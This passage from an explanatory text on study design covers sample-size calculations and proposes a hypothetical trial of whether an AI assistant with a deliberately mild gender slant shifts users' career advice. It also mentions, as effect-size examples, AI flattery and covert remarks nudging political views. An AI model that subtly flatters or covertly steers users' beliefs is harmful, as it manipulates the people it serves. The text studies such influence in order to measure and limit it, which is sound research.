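For 80% power at 5% significance, the true difference again has to be 2.8 times its standard error, the typical amount by which an estimate varies by chance. When two groups of *n* people each have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/*n*). The number of people needed in each group to detect an effect of *d* standard deviations is therefore

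*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

This gives 392 people per group for an effect of 0.2 SD, such as the effect of flattery on people's satisfaction with their social contacts, and about 13,600 per group for 0.034 SD, the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income.

Researchers need fewer participants if they measure everyone before the trial. Much of the variation in final answers comes from differences that existed at the start, and adjusting for the earlier answers removes that variation. If the correlation between people's earlier and later answers is *ρ*, the number of participants needed falls to (1 − *ρ*²) times the original.

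| Effect | No adjustment | *ρ* = 0.7 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 174 | 89 | 33 |
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 200 | 75 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 800 | 300 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 6,900 | 2,600 |

A long, reliable questionnaire usually has a higher *ρ* than a single question, so taking a few more minutes of each participant's time can reduce the number of participants needed by thousands. But *ρ* tends to fall as the gap between surveys grows, and asking people about a subject beforehand may alert them to it.

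Dropout and incomplete exposure also increase the number of participants a trial needs. If researchers expect a fifth of participants to drop out, they have to recruit 25% more. If the slant reaches only half of the people assigned to it and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is half as large and the trial needs four times as many people. The share of people the slant reaches is therefore at least as important to the cost of a trial as the precision of its questionnaires.

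Akbulut and colleagues set their smallest effect of interest at 0.30 SD before they began. They planned for 380 people per group instead of 174 because they wanted at least 90% power and had to allow for testing several outcomes. Zhao and colleagues also planned to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD. Trials planned this way are suited to finding fairly large effects, and a null result from one does little to rule out an effect of 0.05 SD.

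### A twelve-week trial of a mild gender slant

A trial can use the running example about nurses and engineers to compare two versions of the assistant. In both, the software chooses the sex of each invented worker at random. In the balanced version, the probability that a worker is a woman matches the share of women in that occupation, which is 87.3% for nurses and 21.8% for civil engineers. In the slanted version, the probabilities are 95% and 10%, and those for other occupations shift by similar amounts. The software never changes the sex of a real person or of a character whose sex the user has specified. The trial goes ahead only if reviewers pass unlabelled single answers from both versions at the same rate.

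Participants would see only about three relevant answers in twelve weeks of ordinary use, at the earlier estimate of 13 a year. That is too few for the trial, so they do a short task with the assistant every weekday, such as drafting a story or a training exercise. Each answer includes two workers from mostly female occupations and two from mostly male ones, for a total of 240 over the trial. If all the occupations had the same figures as nursing and civil engineering, people using the balanced assistant would see about 41 workers who don't fit the stereotype, and people using the slanted one would see 18.

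| Group | Recruits | Weeks 1–12 | Weeks 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 1,000 | Slanted assistant | Balanced assistant |
| Balanced | 1,000 | Balanced assistant | Balanced assistant |
| Exposed once | 1,000 | Balanced assistant until a single stereotyped answer on the last day | Balanced assistant |
| No AI | 250 | The same tasks without AI | No AI |

The single exposure comes on the last day so that the single-exposure group and the slanted group have seen a stereotyped answer equally recently. One day of the slanted version would differ from the balanced one by less than half a worker on average, so both groups instead get an answer that day in which all four workers fit the stereotype. The balanced assistant would produce such an answer nearly half the time anyway. Any difference between the groups should then come from the earlier weeks.

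The group without AI shows whether the balanced assistant changes people, and whether answers drift over twelve weeks for other reasons. It is smaller because paying people to abstain is expensive. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid, twelve weeks would cost $480 per person, or $120,000 for the group. The extra money could also keep more of this group in the study than of the others, so the main comparison is between the slanted and balanced groups.

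The main outcome is career advice. Before the trial and in weeks 12 and 16, participants read profiles of fictional school-leavers and rate how strongly they would recommend various jobs to each. The same profile has a girl's name for some participants and a boy's name for others. A participant's score is how much more strongly they recommend jobs held mostly by the school-leaver's own sex. Participants also estimate what share of nurses and engineers are women, so the researchers can see whether factual beliefs change separately from advice.

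The researchers set the harm threshold at 0.10 SD and publish it before recruiting anyone. In the earlier example, a fall of 0.1 SD in girls' interest in engineering cut applications by 18%, and a shift in adults' advice would probably affect girls less than that. The threshold is therefore cautious, but it is still a judgement, and readers who disagree can apply their own to the published interval.

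They also fix how they will interpret the difference between the slanted and balanced groups in week 12:

- If the whole 95% confidence interval is above 0.10 SD, the slant exceeds the harm threshold.
- If the whole interval is below 0.10 SD, the slant is under the threshold at this dose and over this period.
- If the interval includes 0.10 SD, the trial hasn't settled the question.

With a *ρ* of 0.7, the trial needs 800 people to finish in each of the three large groups, and recruiting 1,000 in each allows for a fifth to drop out. If the slant has no effect, the trial has an 80% chance of placing the whole interval below the threshold. It would have the same chance of placing the whole interval above the threshold if the true effect were about 0.20 SD.

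The software counts how many workers of each sex each participant sees, including in conversations outside the tasks. The researchers report the average and spread of these counts, but they compare participants by assigned group, because comparing those who saw more slanted answers with those who saw fewer would repeat the problem with heavy users in the trial by Fang and colleagues. If the average participant has seen less than half the planned number of workers by week 6, the researchers extend the trial instead of strengthening the slant. An independent committee checks a brief survey in week 6 and can stop the trial if advice has shifted by more than 0.3 SD.

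Following people for this long makes very small effects per answer detectable. If the effects don't fade, 60 daily answers that each contribute 0.0017 SD add up to 0.10 SD. A trial that gave each person one answer would need more than five million people in each group to detect an effect that small. If the effects have a half-life of a week, each answer would have to contribute about 0.012 SD to produce the same total.

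The survey in week 16 measures how much of the effect remains after four weeks with the balanced assistant. A difference of 0.10 SD in week 12 would fall to 0.006 SD by week 16 if the half-life were one week, and to 0.084 SD if it were 3.6 months. The margin of error would be about 0.07 SD, so the trial could reliably distinguish the two half-lives only if the effect in week 12 were larger.
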